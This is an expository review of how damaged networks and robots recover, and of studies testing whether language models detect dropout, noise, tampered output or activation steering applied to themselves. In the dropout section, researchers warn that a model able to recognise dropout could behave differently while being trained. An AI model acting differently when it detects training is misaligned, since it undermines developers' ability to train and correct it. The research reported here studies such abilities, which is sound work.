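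Saeedghalati and Abbassian also tested a model that has no trainer. Its 100 simulated neurons gain or lose connections until each one's average firing rate is close to 0.5. Removing ten neurons slowly again disturbed the network less than removing them together. Each neuron's distance from 0.5 is a signal about its own state that guides the repair. The researchers built in this minimal form of self-monitoring. The signal doesn't show whether a neighbouring neuron was lost or outside input changed. Disability in this model means uneven firing rates. The network performs no task, so the test can't show whether a lost ability would return.

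Slow damage can be worse than sudden damage if the network gets too little retraining after each loss. In the pronunciation network, researchers cut 1 percent of the connections from the letters at a time, with 20 passes of retraining after each cut. With 70 percent of the connections gone, the network read 25 percent of rare irregular words correctly. After a single 70 percent cut and 600 passes of retraining, it read about 45 percent correctly. The gradually damaged network had received more retraining overall, but only 20 passes since its latest loss. A fair comparison of slow and sudden damage should therefore match both the total damage and the amount of retraining after the last lesion.

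### Retraining larger networks

This difference between sudden and gradual damage affects how to read the results for VGG-19, the image-recognition network that came within four points of its original accuracy with about 80 percent of one layer's filters gone. Meyes and colleagues did not remove those filters in a single step. In each round they chose a random quarter of the layer's filters, some of which were already gone from earlier rounds. If the removed filters stay removed, the expected share missing after $k$ rounds is

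$$1 - 0.75^k$$

Removing 82 percent therefore takes about six rounds. Between rounds, the researchers retrained the network for at least five passes and continued until its accuracy had almost stopped improving. Six rounds would take at least 30 passes. The result shows that VGG-19 can adapt to a series of moderate losses, but it may not recover as well from losing 80 percent of the filters at once.

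The network's fast recovery after one lesion is also less remarkable than it sounds. It took only one pass through the training set, but that set has 1.2 million labelled pictures. During retraining the researchers tracked top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. That measure can return to normal while some first choices are still wrong.

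The layers before the lesion, which Meyes and colleagues kept fixed, still supplied all the visual features they had learned. The later layers might have recovered the lost accuracy by learning to use those features differently, without much help from what the damaged layer still stored. One could check this by putting random weights in the damaged layer and every layer after it, then retraining on the same pictures for one pass. Any advantage of the lesioned network over the randomized one would measure how much the surviving weights in those layers contributed.

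For language models with missing layers, the comparison should also include a simple repair that leaves the remaining weights unchanged. The linear maps that Su and colleagues fitted to the shortened Llama-3.1-8B reversed 57 percent of the rise in perplexity and 36 percent of the rise in its logarithm, which is the loss that training reduces. Part of the damage was therefore a mismatch between the remaining layers that a linear correction could fix. If retraining such a model restored a third of the lost performance, it might have corrected the same mismatch without relearning anything the deleted layers computed.

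### What relearning shows about stored structure

Relearning speed alone is a poor guide to how much knowledge survived a lesion, because it also depends on how easy the task is, how large each weight change is and how many examples each pass contains. If a lesioned network relearns faster than the untrained baseline, that shows only that the old weights are a better starting point. They might hold specific facts or just features that are useful for many tasks.

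Transfer to items left out of retraining can reveal more than recovery on the retrained items. If the omitted items improve in a network that had learned them before the damage, but not in one that never had, the surviving weights must still hold some information about them. Comparing transfer after matched lesions at different sites then helps locate the structured parts of the task in the network, as it did in Plaut's reading network.

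As with VGG-19, the error signal that drives relearning comes from the trainer. In Stone and Jupp's network, each training step changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = \eta \sum_i (d_i - y_i)\, x_i$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ the network's answer, $d_i$ the correct answer and $\eta$ the size of the step. The trainer supplies $d_i$, and neither the old weights nor the damage appears anywhere in the rule.

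## Systems built to recover, with and without a self-model

Engineers have built robots that can walk again after losing part of a leg. Because they wrote the recovery procedure, they know what information it uses. Nobody knows this in advance about a trained language model. Two well-known robots regain a usable gait after similar damage, one by inferring how its body has changed and the other without ever diagnosing the damage.

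### Inferring the body's shape

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson tested a four-legged robot that started without a description of how its parts fitted together. It had eight motorised joints and two sensors that measured how far its body tilted. Its software worked in a cycle:

1. The robot makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
2. The software builds 15 simulated bodies, the candidate self-models, and adjusts them until they tilt in roughly the same way.
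3. It searches for a new movement on which the candidates' predictions disagree most.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the software uses the result to improve the candidates.
5. After 16 cycles, the software tries out gaits on the most accurate candidate, and the robot walks with the best one.

The third step keeps the number of physical movements low. If half the candidates have a short left leg and half have a long one, a movement that puts weight on that leg will rule out one group.

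The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The software restarts the cycle when sensor readings stop matching expected values, or when it receives an outside signal. It starts from the best earlier model, keeps the arrangement of the limbs and changes only their sizes. With another 16 movements, it could infer that one leg had become shorter, and it produced a new gait that kept the robot moving forward.

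Bongard told Scientific American that earlier robots might have attempted hundreds of thousands of movements to overcome an injury. A planetary rover that tried this might damage itself further or fall off a cliff. The 2006 robot did its trial and error in software instead, running about 250,000 simulations.

The researchers compared this method with two versions that used random movements, running each version 30 times before the damage and 30 times after. The version that chose informative movements was better at inferring both the original body and the shortened leg. However, all three versions built self-models, so the comparison doesn't show whether recovery needs one.

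Also, after the damage, the software could account for a mismatch only by changing the size of a limb in its model. If someone had tilted the floor under an intact robot, the software might have inferred that a leg was short.

### Guided trial and error

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a six-legged robot that recovers from damage without working out what is broken. Its gait depends on 36 numbers, too many to search by testing a real robot. The researchers therefore sorted gaits by the share of time each leg touches the ground. Each share can take five values, which gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ types of gait.

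Before the robot is damaged, a computer looks for the fastest gait of each type. It starts with random gaits in a simulation of the intact robot. It then repeatedly picks a stored gait, alters it slightly, and keeps the new version if it is faster than the stored gait of the same type. After 40 million repetitions, which took about two weeks on one computer, the resulting map held about 13,000 gaits and their simulated speeds.

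When the robot slows down, it tests a promising gait from the map, measures its speed with an onboard camera and updates its predictions for similar gaits. After one test of gait $c$, ignoring measurement noise, the predicted speed of any gait $x$ is

$$\mu(x) = P(x) + k(x,c)\,\big[m(c) - P(c)\big]$$

where $P$ is the simulated speed and $m$ the measured one. The similarity $k(x,c)$ is 1 when the two gaits are of the same type and close to 0 when they use the legs very differently.

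Suppose the map gives the first gait a speed of 0.30 metres per second, but the damaged robot reaches only 0.05, a shortfall of 0.25. For a similar gait, with a simulated speed of 0.28 and a similarity of 0.8, the predicted speed drops to 0.08. For a very different gait, with a simulated speed of 0.25 and a similarity of 0.1, it drops only to about 0.23, so this gait is the better choice for the next test. The robot also somewhat favours gaits whose speed is still uncertain. It stops testing when a measured speed exceeds 90 percent of the best speed it now predicts for any gait.

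The researchers ran 40 tests in each condition and compared the results with a standard hand-designed gait. The table gives median speeds in metres per second.

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found by trial and error |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

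Across the four kinds of damage, the robot took a median of 66 seconds and 8 trials to adapt, but it did not return to its old speed. With two legs missing, it reached about half the speed the same method achieved on the intact robot. The stopping rule allows this because each failed test lowers the predictions and therefore the speed that counts as good enough.

The 8 trials can't be compared directly with the 16 movements of the 2006 robot. The 2006 robot used each movement to test its body's shape, while the 8 trials were short walks made after a two-week search.

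After the robot lost its middle left leg, the gaits that used this leg least worked best. The software found them without representing the leg as missing. It only recorded that some types of gait were slower than expected. The same procedure also helped the robot walk on slopes, so it doesn't need to distinguish damage from a change in the ground.

The robot still uses a self-model of some kind when it recovers. It has no model of its damaged body, but it has a map of what it can do, which it uses to choose its behaviour. Cully and colleagues describe the simulator and the updating method as predictive models. The map was also essential, because a standard search through the original 36 numbers did not find a working gait.

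### Learned self-models and damage

More recent robots learn self-models with neural networks. Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022), in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, used a four-legged robot with a camera pointing at the ground. A network takes five images and a proposed motor command and predicts how the robot's body will move. The robot compares up to 100 commands and carries out the one with the best predicted result.

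A second network estimates from the images how the robot actually moved. When the researchers replaced the right hind leg with one whose end they had cut in half, the prediction and the estimate differed sharply, and the robot veered right when it tried to walk straight. The robot then made random movements for about 30 minutes. After retraining on the 7,000 steps it had recorded, it could walk forward again.

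As a control, the same damaged robot used the same planning method with the old self-model and with the updated one. It walked straight only with the updated one, so its recovery depended on changing the self-model. The evidence that it had detected a fault in its own body is weaker, because a slippery floor or a poor image could also cause a mismatch. The researchers scattered slippery paper on the floor to test the robot's walking, not its ability to detect damage.

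Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, found that blur and image noise impaired robots' visual self-models, including their use in damage recovery. Cleaning up the images restored performance to near its original level. A robot that relies on a camera therefore needs some way to distinguish damage to its body from a problem with its images.

Collecting new data can also be risky for a damaged robot. *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) describes a method that avoids random movements for this reason. The robot keeps walking with its usual gait while its software uses motion-sensor data and simulations of possible damage to identify how its body has changed.

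In June 2026, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues, in *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, reported much faster adaptation in a soft robotic wrist. The wrist senses force from the way its six flexible plastic actuators bend. The researchers first cut and burned dozens of actuators in known places. They used these to train a network $W$ that predicts the forces on an actuator from its pose $p$ and a short code $z$ for its damage. They then chose 30 codes that represent very different kinds of damage and combined the predictions:

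$$\hat{y}(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{30} a_i\, W(p, z_i)$$

After new damage, only the weights $a_i$ change. Fitting them for the whole wrist required 60 seconds of data and 4.5 seconds of computing.

To test the result, the researchers mounted the wrist on a robot arm that used its force readings to slide along a curved surface. The intact wrist stayed in contact for 85 percent of the path. After they burned one actuator and cut another, the wrist failed before the end of the path with its old weights. With new weights, it again stayed in contact for 85 percent of the path, averaged over three trials. A separate force sensor supplied the correct values for fitting the weights, much as a trainer supplies correct answers when a network relearns.

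Such a self-model can be useful without correctly diagnosing the damage. When the researchers glued cut actuators back together, every link was whole, but the fitted codes still differed clearly from those of the undamaged actuators. The glue had changed the actuators' stiffness by about 9 percent. The codes therefore describe how an actuator behaves rather than which of its links are broken.

A self-model can also leave out most of what might go wrong. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026), a humanoid robot learns a three-dimensional model of its own shape and uses it to reach for things. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey, explains that such a robot can pick out its own body among several by sending a motion command and seeing which one moves. But the model covers only geometry, so the robot needed outside support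 when it copied a person's whole-body movements. Such a model could represent a missing hand, but not a weak motor that leaves the body's shape unchanged.

### Patterns that regrow by local rules

Neural cellular automata recover without a model of the whole body or of its abilities. The lizard that Masumori and colleagues damaged is one example. It is a grid of cells that all use the same small network as their rule. Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues introduced the method in 2020 in *Differentiable Model of Morphogenesis*.

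At every step, the network receives a cell's 16 numbers and how quickly each one changes horizontally and vertically across the neighbouring cells. It then adds a small amount to each of the cell's numbers. The network has about 8,000 weights and never receives the whole grid.

The researchers trained the rule in three ways, so we can see what training with damage contributed. They first trained it only to grow a picture from a single cell within a certain number of steps. When they let these patterns run longer, some died out and others kept growing.

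They then also trained the rule to keep the finished picture stable. They reused patterns from earlier training steps as starting points for later ones, which trained the rule to correct incomplete or faulty pictures. This made the picture an attractor. When the researchers cut away half of each pattern or a square from its centre, the lizard regrew well, although they had never trained it on deliberate damage. Other patterns grew out of control, failed to respond or destroyed themselves. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), Mordvintsev's virtual butterflies also began to regenerate spontaneously.

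In the third kind of training, the researchers took eight stored patterns at a time and erased a random circle from each of the three best. The resulting rules regrew the picture much better, even after rectangular cuts, which training had not included. Training for stability had already produced some regrowth, but training with damage made it more reliable and extended it to more kinds of damage. The researchers showed these differences in animations of individual patterns and did not report recovery rates.

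Regrowth doesn't require a signal that means "damage". Cells at the edge of a wound and cells at the edge of a growing pattern both have empty neighbours, so the same rule can fill the space in both cases. Each cell does respond to the state of its neighbours, which is a very limited form of monitoring. Training could also have produced a damage signal in each cell's twelve hidden numbers. To test this, an experimenter could look for values that occur near wounds but never during normal growth, copy them into an intact lizard pattern, and see whether they trigger regrowth there.

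Erasing a patch of the lizard also leaves the rule intact. Setting some of the rule's weights to zero would impair every cell at once, and the automaton has no process that could restore those weights.

### Removing a self-model

Lesioning a self-model is another way to find out what it contributes. Phua (2025) did this in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, using small artificial agents that move around a grid. The title refers to theories that link consciousness to a system's representation of its own states, but Phua states that the agents are not conscious.

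Each agent has a recurrent network of 64 units and a workspace, which is a memory with four slots of 16 numbers each. A separate self-model module receives the activity of the recurrent units, a summary of the workspace, the scores of the agent's possible actions and two measures of uncertainty. The part that reports confidence reads only the output of this module. The part that chooses actions bypasses the module and reads the workspace.

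In the main task, the agent sees a noisy cue of one of two types and goes to one of two places to report the type. On half the trials it also gives a confidence between 0 and 1. A value above 0.5 counts as a bet, which wins a point if the agent was right and loses one if it was wrong. Agents learned to act by imitating a program that had the correct answers. They learned confidence from labels marking whether their own decisions were correct.

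Phua then set the self-model's output to zero, without further training, in 20 agents trained from different random starting points. Task accuracy hardly changed, falling from 88.5 to 88.2 percent. But the chance that a correct trial received higher confidence than an incorrect one fell from 92 percent to 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. Replacing the self-model's output with noise or shuffling it had the same effect, so the loss did not depend on using zeros.

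Without the module, confidence stayed close to 0.54 on every trial. Since this is above 0.5, the agent would almost always bet. At 88.2 percent accuracy, it would earn an average of

$$0.882 - 0.118 = 0.764$$

points per bet. An equally accurate agent that recognised all its mistakes would earn 0.882, so even perfect monitoring would add only about 0.12 points per trial. A lesion can therefore abolish monitoring completely and still have a small effect on the score.

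The result follows largely from how Phua connected the parts. The confidence output had no other source of information about the trial, so it could not vary usefully without the module. The module had no route to the agent's actions, so removing it could not impair them. The experiment confirms that training put useful information into the module, but it does not show that a network built without such a module would develop one.

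Phua calls the result a double dissociation, but it is a single one, because no lesion impaired accuracy while sparing confidence. Removing the workspace but keeping the self-model also reduced confidence judgements to chance. Poor calibration alone therefore can't show that a self-model is damaged, since an intact one may have lost its source of information.

The workspace lesions affected performance much more in another task, where agents had to remember two cues. Agents reported both cues correctly in 99.5 percent of trials with four slots, 28.1 percent with two, and none with the workspace removed. This result also reflects the wiring, because the cues could reach the agents' actions only through the workspace.

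In a further experiment, Phua added noise to the workspace. Agents without a self-model dropped to 75 percent accuracy at a noise level of only 0.04, while agents with one stayed above 80 percent at 0.50. The agents with a self-model remained robust when Phua switched it off and let their actions depend directly on the workspace, so their robustness must have come from something in their design or training other than the self-model's operation.

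The size of this benefit is less certain. In a smaller follow-up with five agents that had self-models, two dropped to 75 percent accuracy at a noise level of about 0.17. All the agents worked in simple grid worlds, and none had to repair itself, so the experiments can't show whether calibrated confidence would help a damaged system recover.

### Observations that separate the cases

Systems can therefore show similar recovery whether they use a model of the body, a model of abilities or only local rules. Giving a system a new task after it recovers could reveal more about which of these it uses than the recovery itself. Once the 2006 robot has inferred that its leg is shorter, its software can use the revised body model to plan a turn before the robot has tried one. The six-legged robot's map contains only forward speeds, so turning would require a new map or more trials. This test works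 only if the designers did not prepare for the new task, because they could have stored turning gaits in advance.

Blocking the updates after damage is also informative. The robot with the camera veered off course when it used its old self-model. But this test doesn't identify what a system represents. The six-legged robot has no model of its damaged body, yet it would also keep using the same failed gait if it could not update its predictions.

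An experimenter could instead change the self-model of an undamaged robot. If one leg were shortened in the 2006 robot's model and the software were prevented from correcting the error, the robot should walk, turn and balance in ways that suit a shorter leg. The six-legged robot has no single value for leg length to change. Lowering the predicted speeds of gaits that rely on one leg could make it avoid that leg when walking, but would give it no information about how to turn or balance.

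## Whether language models register interference with their own computation

A language model can answer questions about itself, so researchers can interfere with its activity and ask it whether anything changed. They can look for three different effects. The interference may leave a trace in the model's activations that lets an observer tell an altered run from a normal one. The model may report the interference correctly, which requires its answers to differ between altered and normal runs. Or it may correct its behaviour in a way that depends on the trace, so that removing the trace stops the correction.

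Almost any interference large enough to affect a model's output leaves a trace in its computation, so a trace alone is weak evidence that the model registers the interference. Its reports and corrections of the interference are stronger evidence, but only if it could not have produced them by reading its own visible text or guessing from the question.

### Locating dropout and noise

Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They put two sentences in a prompt, disturbed the model's activations on one of them, and asked the model to pick the perturbed sentence. They disturbed the output of the attention and MLP parts in every layer, using either dropout or random noise. For each number $x_i$ in those outputs,

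$$\text{dropout: } x_i \to \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p \\ x_i/(1-p) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad \text{noise: } x_i \to x_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is a random number with an average of zero. Neither method changes the average value. With $p = 0.5$, for example, a 4 becomes 0 half the time and 8 the other half. The disturbance therefore has no meaning of its own that could push the model towards a particular word.

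Once the disturbance was strong enough, every model picked the right sentence at least about 80 percent of the time, and most made no mistakes. Disturbing only the first third of the layers worked slightly better than disturbing all of them.

Disturbing a sentence might make the models more likely to choose it, whatever the question. To test this, the researchers again disturbed one of two sentences, but asked a question such as which one was about animals. If the disturbance had decided the answer, the models would have been right half the time. They were right more than 95 percent of the time over a range of disturbance strengths at which they could also locate the disturbed sentence. This rules out a strong bias toward the disturbed sentence but not a weak one, because the questions were so easy that a weak bias would not have changed the answers. A question with no right answer, such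 as which sentence the experimenter likes better, would be a more sensitive control.

When the prompt contained the same sentence twice and the researchers disturbed the second copy, most models gave that copy a higher probability than they did without the disturbance. The models were therefore not simply picking the sentence with the less probable words. Fornasiere and colleagues speculate that the models might track how far their activations lie from the usual range.

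The models seem to have developed this ability without anyone training them for it. The researchers tested versions of one model, Olmo3.1-32B, from different stages of its training. The ability appeared towards the end of pretraining, when the model was only learning to predict text, and accuracy exceeded 95 percent in every later stage.

In a harder test, the researchers gave the models one sentence and asked whether they had perturbed it. With no disturbance, no model answered yes more than 12.6 percent of the time. At the strongest disturbance tested, most answered yes at least 66 percent of the time for dropout and 96 percent for noise. The researchers also asked unrelated questions, including whether a coin had landed on heads, and concluded that the disturbance was not just making the models more likely to answer yes to any question.

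Olmo3.1-32B rarely said yes when asked whether there had been a disturbance, although it located disturbed sentences accurately. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers had made it more likely to say no whenever a question had no clear answer. A model can therefore have usable information about a disturbance and still answer that there was none.

Naming the type of disturbance, dropout or noise, was harder still. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became more accurate as both types grew stronger, and Qwen3-32B still labeled nearly every trial dropout. At the lowest strengths, it was right on 95.8 percent of dropout trials and 4.4 percent of noise trials, an average of 50.1 percent, where guessing would give 50. At the highest strengths, it was right on 99.0 percent of dropout trials and 14.5 percent of noise trials, an average of 56.8 percent.

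The model did better when the researchers offered the words "masking" and "jitter" instead, identifying noise correctly in up to 86.7 percent of trials. None of 50 pairs of unrelated labels produced the same pattern. Both Qwen models also learned more slowly from labelled examples when the researchers swapped the labels. This suggests some link between the disturbances and what the models had learned about those words, though Fornasiere and colleagues cannot explain it. They warn that if the ability extends to training, where developers often use dropout, a model could recognise the dropout and behave differently while it is being trained.

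### Answers that stay the same

Ferrara (2026) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, based on more than 78,000 measurements on eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara gave the models questions from standard benchmarks. On some runs, Ferrara altered one site inside the model, usually the residual stream at layer 16, and then asked the model whether its computation had changed. On sham runs, Ferrara asked the same question without altering anything.

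The main score, AUROC, is the chance that the model's answer points more strongly to a change on an altered run than on a sham run, with ties counting half. For yes-or-no answers it reduces to

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(H - F)$$

where $H$ is the share of altered runs on which the model says yes and $F$ the share of sham runs. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, $H$ exceeded $F$ by only 0.0014, so the score was 0.5007. A coin toss would score 0.5. Ferrara also used a test that sets an upper limit on an effect, and put the models' advantage over chance below 0.0015.

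That limit applies to two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which supplied all 11,216 pairs. The comparison of all eight models has 508 usable pairs, with 10 to 94 per model, which is too few to rule out a modest ability in any one of them.

The activations of both heavily tested models contained information about the alteration. A simple classifier that read activations at the altered site distinguished altered runs from sham runs 95.8 percent of the time in Qwen2.5-7B and 75 percent in Mistral-7B. When it read later layers, it made no errors on 48 test cases. Ferrara also trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report one kind of alteration, and it answered all 200 test trials correctly. This shows that the scoring method can detect a correct report and that a model of this size can learn to give one.

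Ferrara also applied a random disturbance at the same site as a further control, and some of these results were less negative. GLM-4-9B reported a change on 38 percent of those runs, compared with 7 percent of runs with the intended alteration and 5 percent of sham runs. Phi-4 reported a change on 58 percent of the randomly disturbed runs and about 30 percent of the others. Ferrara interprets this as a response to disturbance in general rather than to the object altered. Fornasiere and colleagues were testing for that general response, and these two models' answers did change with the disturbance. But Ferrara did not ask unrelated yes-or-no questions, so the random disturbance might only have made the models more inclined to say yes.

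On all 190 scored trials, Qwen2.5-7B's answer was that nothing had changed, but its average stated confidence in that answer was 0.86 on sham runs and 0.62 on altered ones. Phua connected his agents' confidence output to a self-model, but nobody built such a connection into Qwen2.5-7B. The drop could mean that the model used information about its own state, or only that disturbed activations make any answer less certain. Asking for its confidence in an unrelated answer would help distinguish these explanations.

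### Why the two results need not conflict

The studies differ in almost every part of the test.

| | Fornasiere and colleagues | Ferrara |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which of two sentences, yes or no, and which kind of disturbance | Mainly whether the computation changed |
| Where the interference acts | Usually every layer, throughout one sentence | One site at a time, usually at layer 16 |
| Strength | A range fitted to each model | One strength for most models |
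| Answer scored | The most likely next token after a prepared opening | A written answer in a fixed format, left out if unreadable |
| Size of models | 8 to 36 billion parameters | 0.5 to 15 billion parameters |

The form of the question alone could produce much of the difference. Suppose a model has an internal measure of how unusual its activity is, which is 2 for a normal sentence and 3 for a disturbed one, and the model says yes only when the measure exceeds 5. It will always say no when asked whether a single sentence was disturbed. When asked which of two sentences was disturbed, it will always be right, because it only has to pick the one with the higher value. Olmo3.1-32B behaved much like this.

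Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, and their results for these models don't contradict each other. Llama-3.1-8B could locate a disturbed sentence but did poorly on Fornasiere and colleagues' yes-or-no question. It also scored near chance in Ferrara's test, though on only 56 pairs. Qwen3-14B located disturbed sentences perfectly when the disturbance was strong, but Ferrara had to exclude it because its written reasoning used up the space allowed for an answer, leaving only 5 of its 384 responses usable.

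The safest conclusion is that some models can compare a strongly disturbed stretch of text with an undisturbed one, but models often fail to report a smaller, more local change. Asking the same models to do both tasks with the same interference would show how much of this difference comes from the format of the question.

### How a correct report could come about

A longer-running dispute over introspection is about what a correct report would show. Ferrara traces it to 2025, when Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added a vector representing a concept to a model's activations. The model sometimes reported that something was unusual and occasionally named the concept. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials where no vector was added.

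Injecting a concept also makes related words more likely. A model might name the concept for that reason alone, without any part of the model reading its own state. Ferrara calls this leakage, and uses "access" for cases where one part of the computation reads or summarises the state of another.

Critics have questioned how much access the results require:

- **Bias towards yes.** Ely Hahami and colleagues found that an injection can make a model more inclined to say yes, whatever the question. They also found that models detect an injection much more reliably than they identify it.
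- **Indifference to content.** Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald describe the effect as content-agnostic, meaning that it does not depend on which concept the experimenter injects. A general sense that something is abnormal would be enough to produce it.
- **Confusion with unusual input.** Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel found that models cannot reliably tell interference with their internal states from a change to their input. They conclude that apparent introspection may be no more than the detection of anomalies.

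On the other side, Ferrara cites evidence from Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues that the effect persists when the experimenter removes the injection before asking about it. The injection is therefore less likely to act directly on the answer, although its effects could remain in the stored activations for earlier tokens.

Dropout and noise avoid the problem of related words because they carry no concept. Detecting them may also require a different ability from detecting injected concepts. Fornasiere and colleagues note that earlier work traced the detection of injected concepts to a late stage of training, but Olmo3.1-32B could locate noise before that stage.

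Singh and colleagues' objection also applies to the sentence-location test. Self-monitoring requires a model to tell a fault in its own computation from an unusual input, and the test doesn't check whether it can. If one sentence had disturbed activations and the other had scrambled spelling, a model that detects only anomalies might pick either one.

### Tampering with a model's output

Interference can also alter the text a model has written. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) had 19 open models answer 100 simple questions and replaced every "the" with another word, such as "scarf", as they wrote, so the models had to continue from the altered text. Using 101 replacement words per question gave 191,900 trials.

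To look for a trace, Cetoli measured surprisal, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the token that comes next:

$$s_t = -\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is the text before it. Cetoli averaged this quantity over the eight tokens after each replacement and subtracted the average for a normal answer to the same question. The difference was positive in all 19 models, ranging from 0.06 to 0.54. A difference of 0.54 means the tokens after a replacement were typically about 58 percent as probable as tokens in the normal answer.

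Other language models then classified the answers. Depending on the model tested, 62 to 97 percent of answers became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word, and 1 to 46 percent included a remark that a word was out of place. Across all models, fewer than 0.1 percent of answers included a statement that one word had replaced another, and no model's rate exceeded 1.3 percent.

When a model did comment, it usually gave a false explanation. Gemma 3 27B said it had used "scarf" in an attempt to be playful, and Qwen2.5-14B blamed a typing mistake in the user's question. Few answers were counted as naming the switch, and one of these also wrongly placed the substitution in the question.

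The rise in surprisal is weak evidence that the models register interference with themselves, because a model reading someone else's text with "scarf" in place of "the" would probably also find the next words harder to predict. Cetoli could check this by giving the model the same altered text as a passage written by the user. Only an additional effect in the model's own output would suggest that it distinguishes its own words from inserted ones. The comparison with whole normal answers is also imprecise, because some positions in a sentence are harder to predict than others.

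The near-absence of correct reports is also limited as evidence, because Cetoli did not ask the models whether anyone had interfered, and the tampering continued while they tried to comment on it. In one case, Qwen2.5-32B wrote that "lantern" was replaced with "lantern", apparently because the software had swapped the word the model was trying to name. Studies that did ask found modest detection rates. Cetoli reports that Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues in November 2025 and Sathvik Napa and colleagues in June 2026 altered models' written reasoning and asked the models whether it had changed.

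The size of the rise in surprisal did not predict how often a model commented on the odd word. The model gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise but commented in only 13 percent of answers. Qwen2.5-14B had a rise a third as large and commented in 46 percent.

### Returning to the topic under steering

Steering pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction as the model writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models how to do ordinary things, such as organising a closet, while steering them towards an unrelated topic. They chose the directions with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic.

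In one example, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate probability while they boosted a feature for body positions. The model began writing about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again with an explanation of probability, even though the researchers were still boosting the feature.

The model restarted in 7.4 percent of steered answers, and its last attempt scored higher than its first in 3.8 percent of all steered answers. Four smaller models improved after a restart in fewer than 1 percent of answers. The researchers found no restarts in 7,892 answers without steering. They counted only explicit restarts, so they would have missed cases where a model returned to the topic without comment.

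To find features involved in restarting, researchers compared activations on answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. They found 26 such features. In 146 answers where the model corrected itself, these features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as in answers that needed no correction. After the correction, their activity fell to 2.1 times that baseline.

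The researchers then zero-ablated all 26 features. The share of answers with a restart fell from 7.4 to 5.5 percent, and the share that improved fell from 3.8 to 2.8 percent. Ablating random features of similar activity did not reduce either figure. The quality of first attempts hardly changed, so the ablation seems to have affected the decision to restart rather than the ability to answer.

Of the studies in this section, this study comes closest to showing a correction that depends on an internal trace. But three-quarters of the restarts remained, and eight of the 26 features were more active in on-topic text, so the set is not a simple detector of off-topic text. A repeat with 20 new questions is too small to add much. In it, the share of answers that improved fell from 5.0 to 3.8 percent, or from about 12 answers to 9.

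The model may also restart in response to the text rather than the steering. McKenzie and colleagues took off-topic openings written by the steered model and gave them to the same model, without steering, as the start of its own answer. It restarted 7 to 13.5 percent of the time, and about 95 percent of those corrections improved the answer. In a steered comparison run on the same questions, it restarted 2 to 3 percent of the time, and about half of those corrections helped. The comparison is uneven because the researchers had selected questions on which the steered model stayed off topic for a long time. Even so, the result shows that a model can restart just from reading what it has written.

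The model's return to the topic after the restart is harder to explain, because the steering is still pushing it off topic. Using 447 answers in which the model had corrected itself, McKenzie and colleagues scored three kinds of steered text for relevance to the question. The model scored 8.7 without help, 30.4 after an on-topic opening as long as the corrected passage, and 54.5 in its own corrected passages. They conclude that recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement, and leave open whether the rest comes from the particular wording of the correction or from an internal mechanism.

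Selection may explain some of the rest. The definition of resistance includes only restarts that led to a better answer, so the corrected passages were all successes, while the other continuations included failures. Letting the model continue many times from the same restart and scoring every continuation would remove this advantage.

Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop if it noticed itself going off topic raised the share of answers with a restart from 7.4 to 31.7 percent, but the restarts succeeded at a similar rate. Training Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples of self-correction also produced more restarts without making them more successful. A phrase such as "wait, that's not right" is therefore poor evidence that a model has found out what went wrong.

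### Interference compared with a lesion

Noise, steering and tampered text change a model's activity or its text but leave every weight and component in place, so they are not structural lesions. Dropout is slightly closer to a lesion because it sets parts of each component's output to zero, but it does so at random and only for one sentence. McKenzie and colleagues' ablation of 26 features was a lesion in the sense used here, but they did it to stop a correction and did not test whether the model could report the ablation.

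Ferrara's tests on three models come closest to asking a model about a lesion. In 19,520 measurements, Ferrara set parts of the residual stream to zero, weakened attention heads or suppressed single features, at depths from layer 8 to 31. The score for detecting a change was 0.5036 over 1,113 usable pairs, again close to chance. Ferrara also asked where the change was. In 967 of 1,184 altered trials, the model's answer was that it could not name a layer.

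Even these alterations applied only while the model processed the prompt, so the altered component was working normally again when the model wrote its answer. A permanent lesion would also affect the answer, and might damage the parts needed to give a correct report. Later components could also hide the loss by compensating for it, either because backups take over or because components that normally counteract the damaged one do so less.

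A permanent lesion would also remove the comparison that made the sentence-location test easy. If a head is missing for the whole prompt, the same damaged network processes both sentences, so the model has no normal activity to compare against. To report the loss, it would need some record of its normal activity in its remaining weights. An experimenter could test this by ablating the same head first for one sentence and then for the entire prompt. A model that succeeded only in the first case could detect a difference between two stretches of its own activity, but not that part of it was missing.

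## Why recovery is weak evidence of a self-model, and what controls would strengthen it

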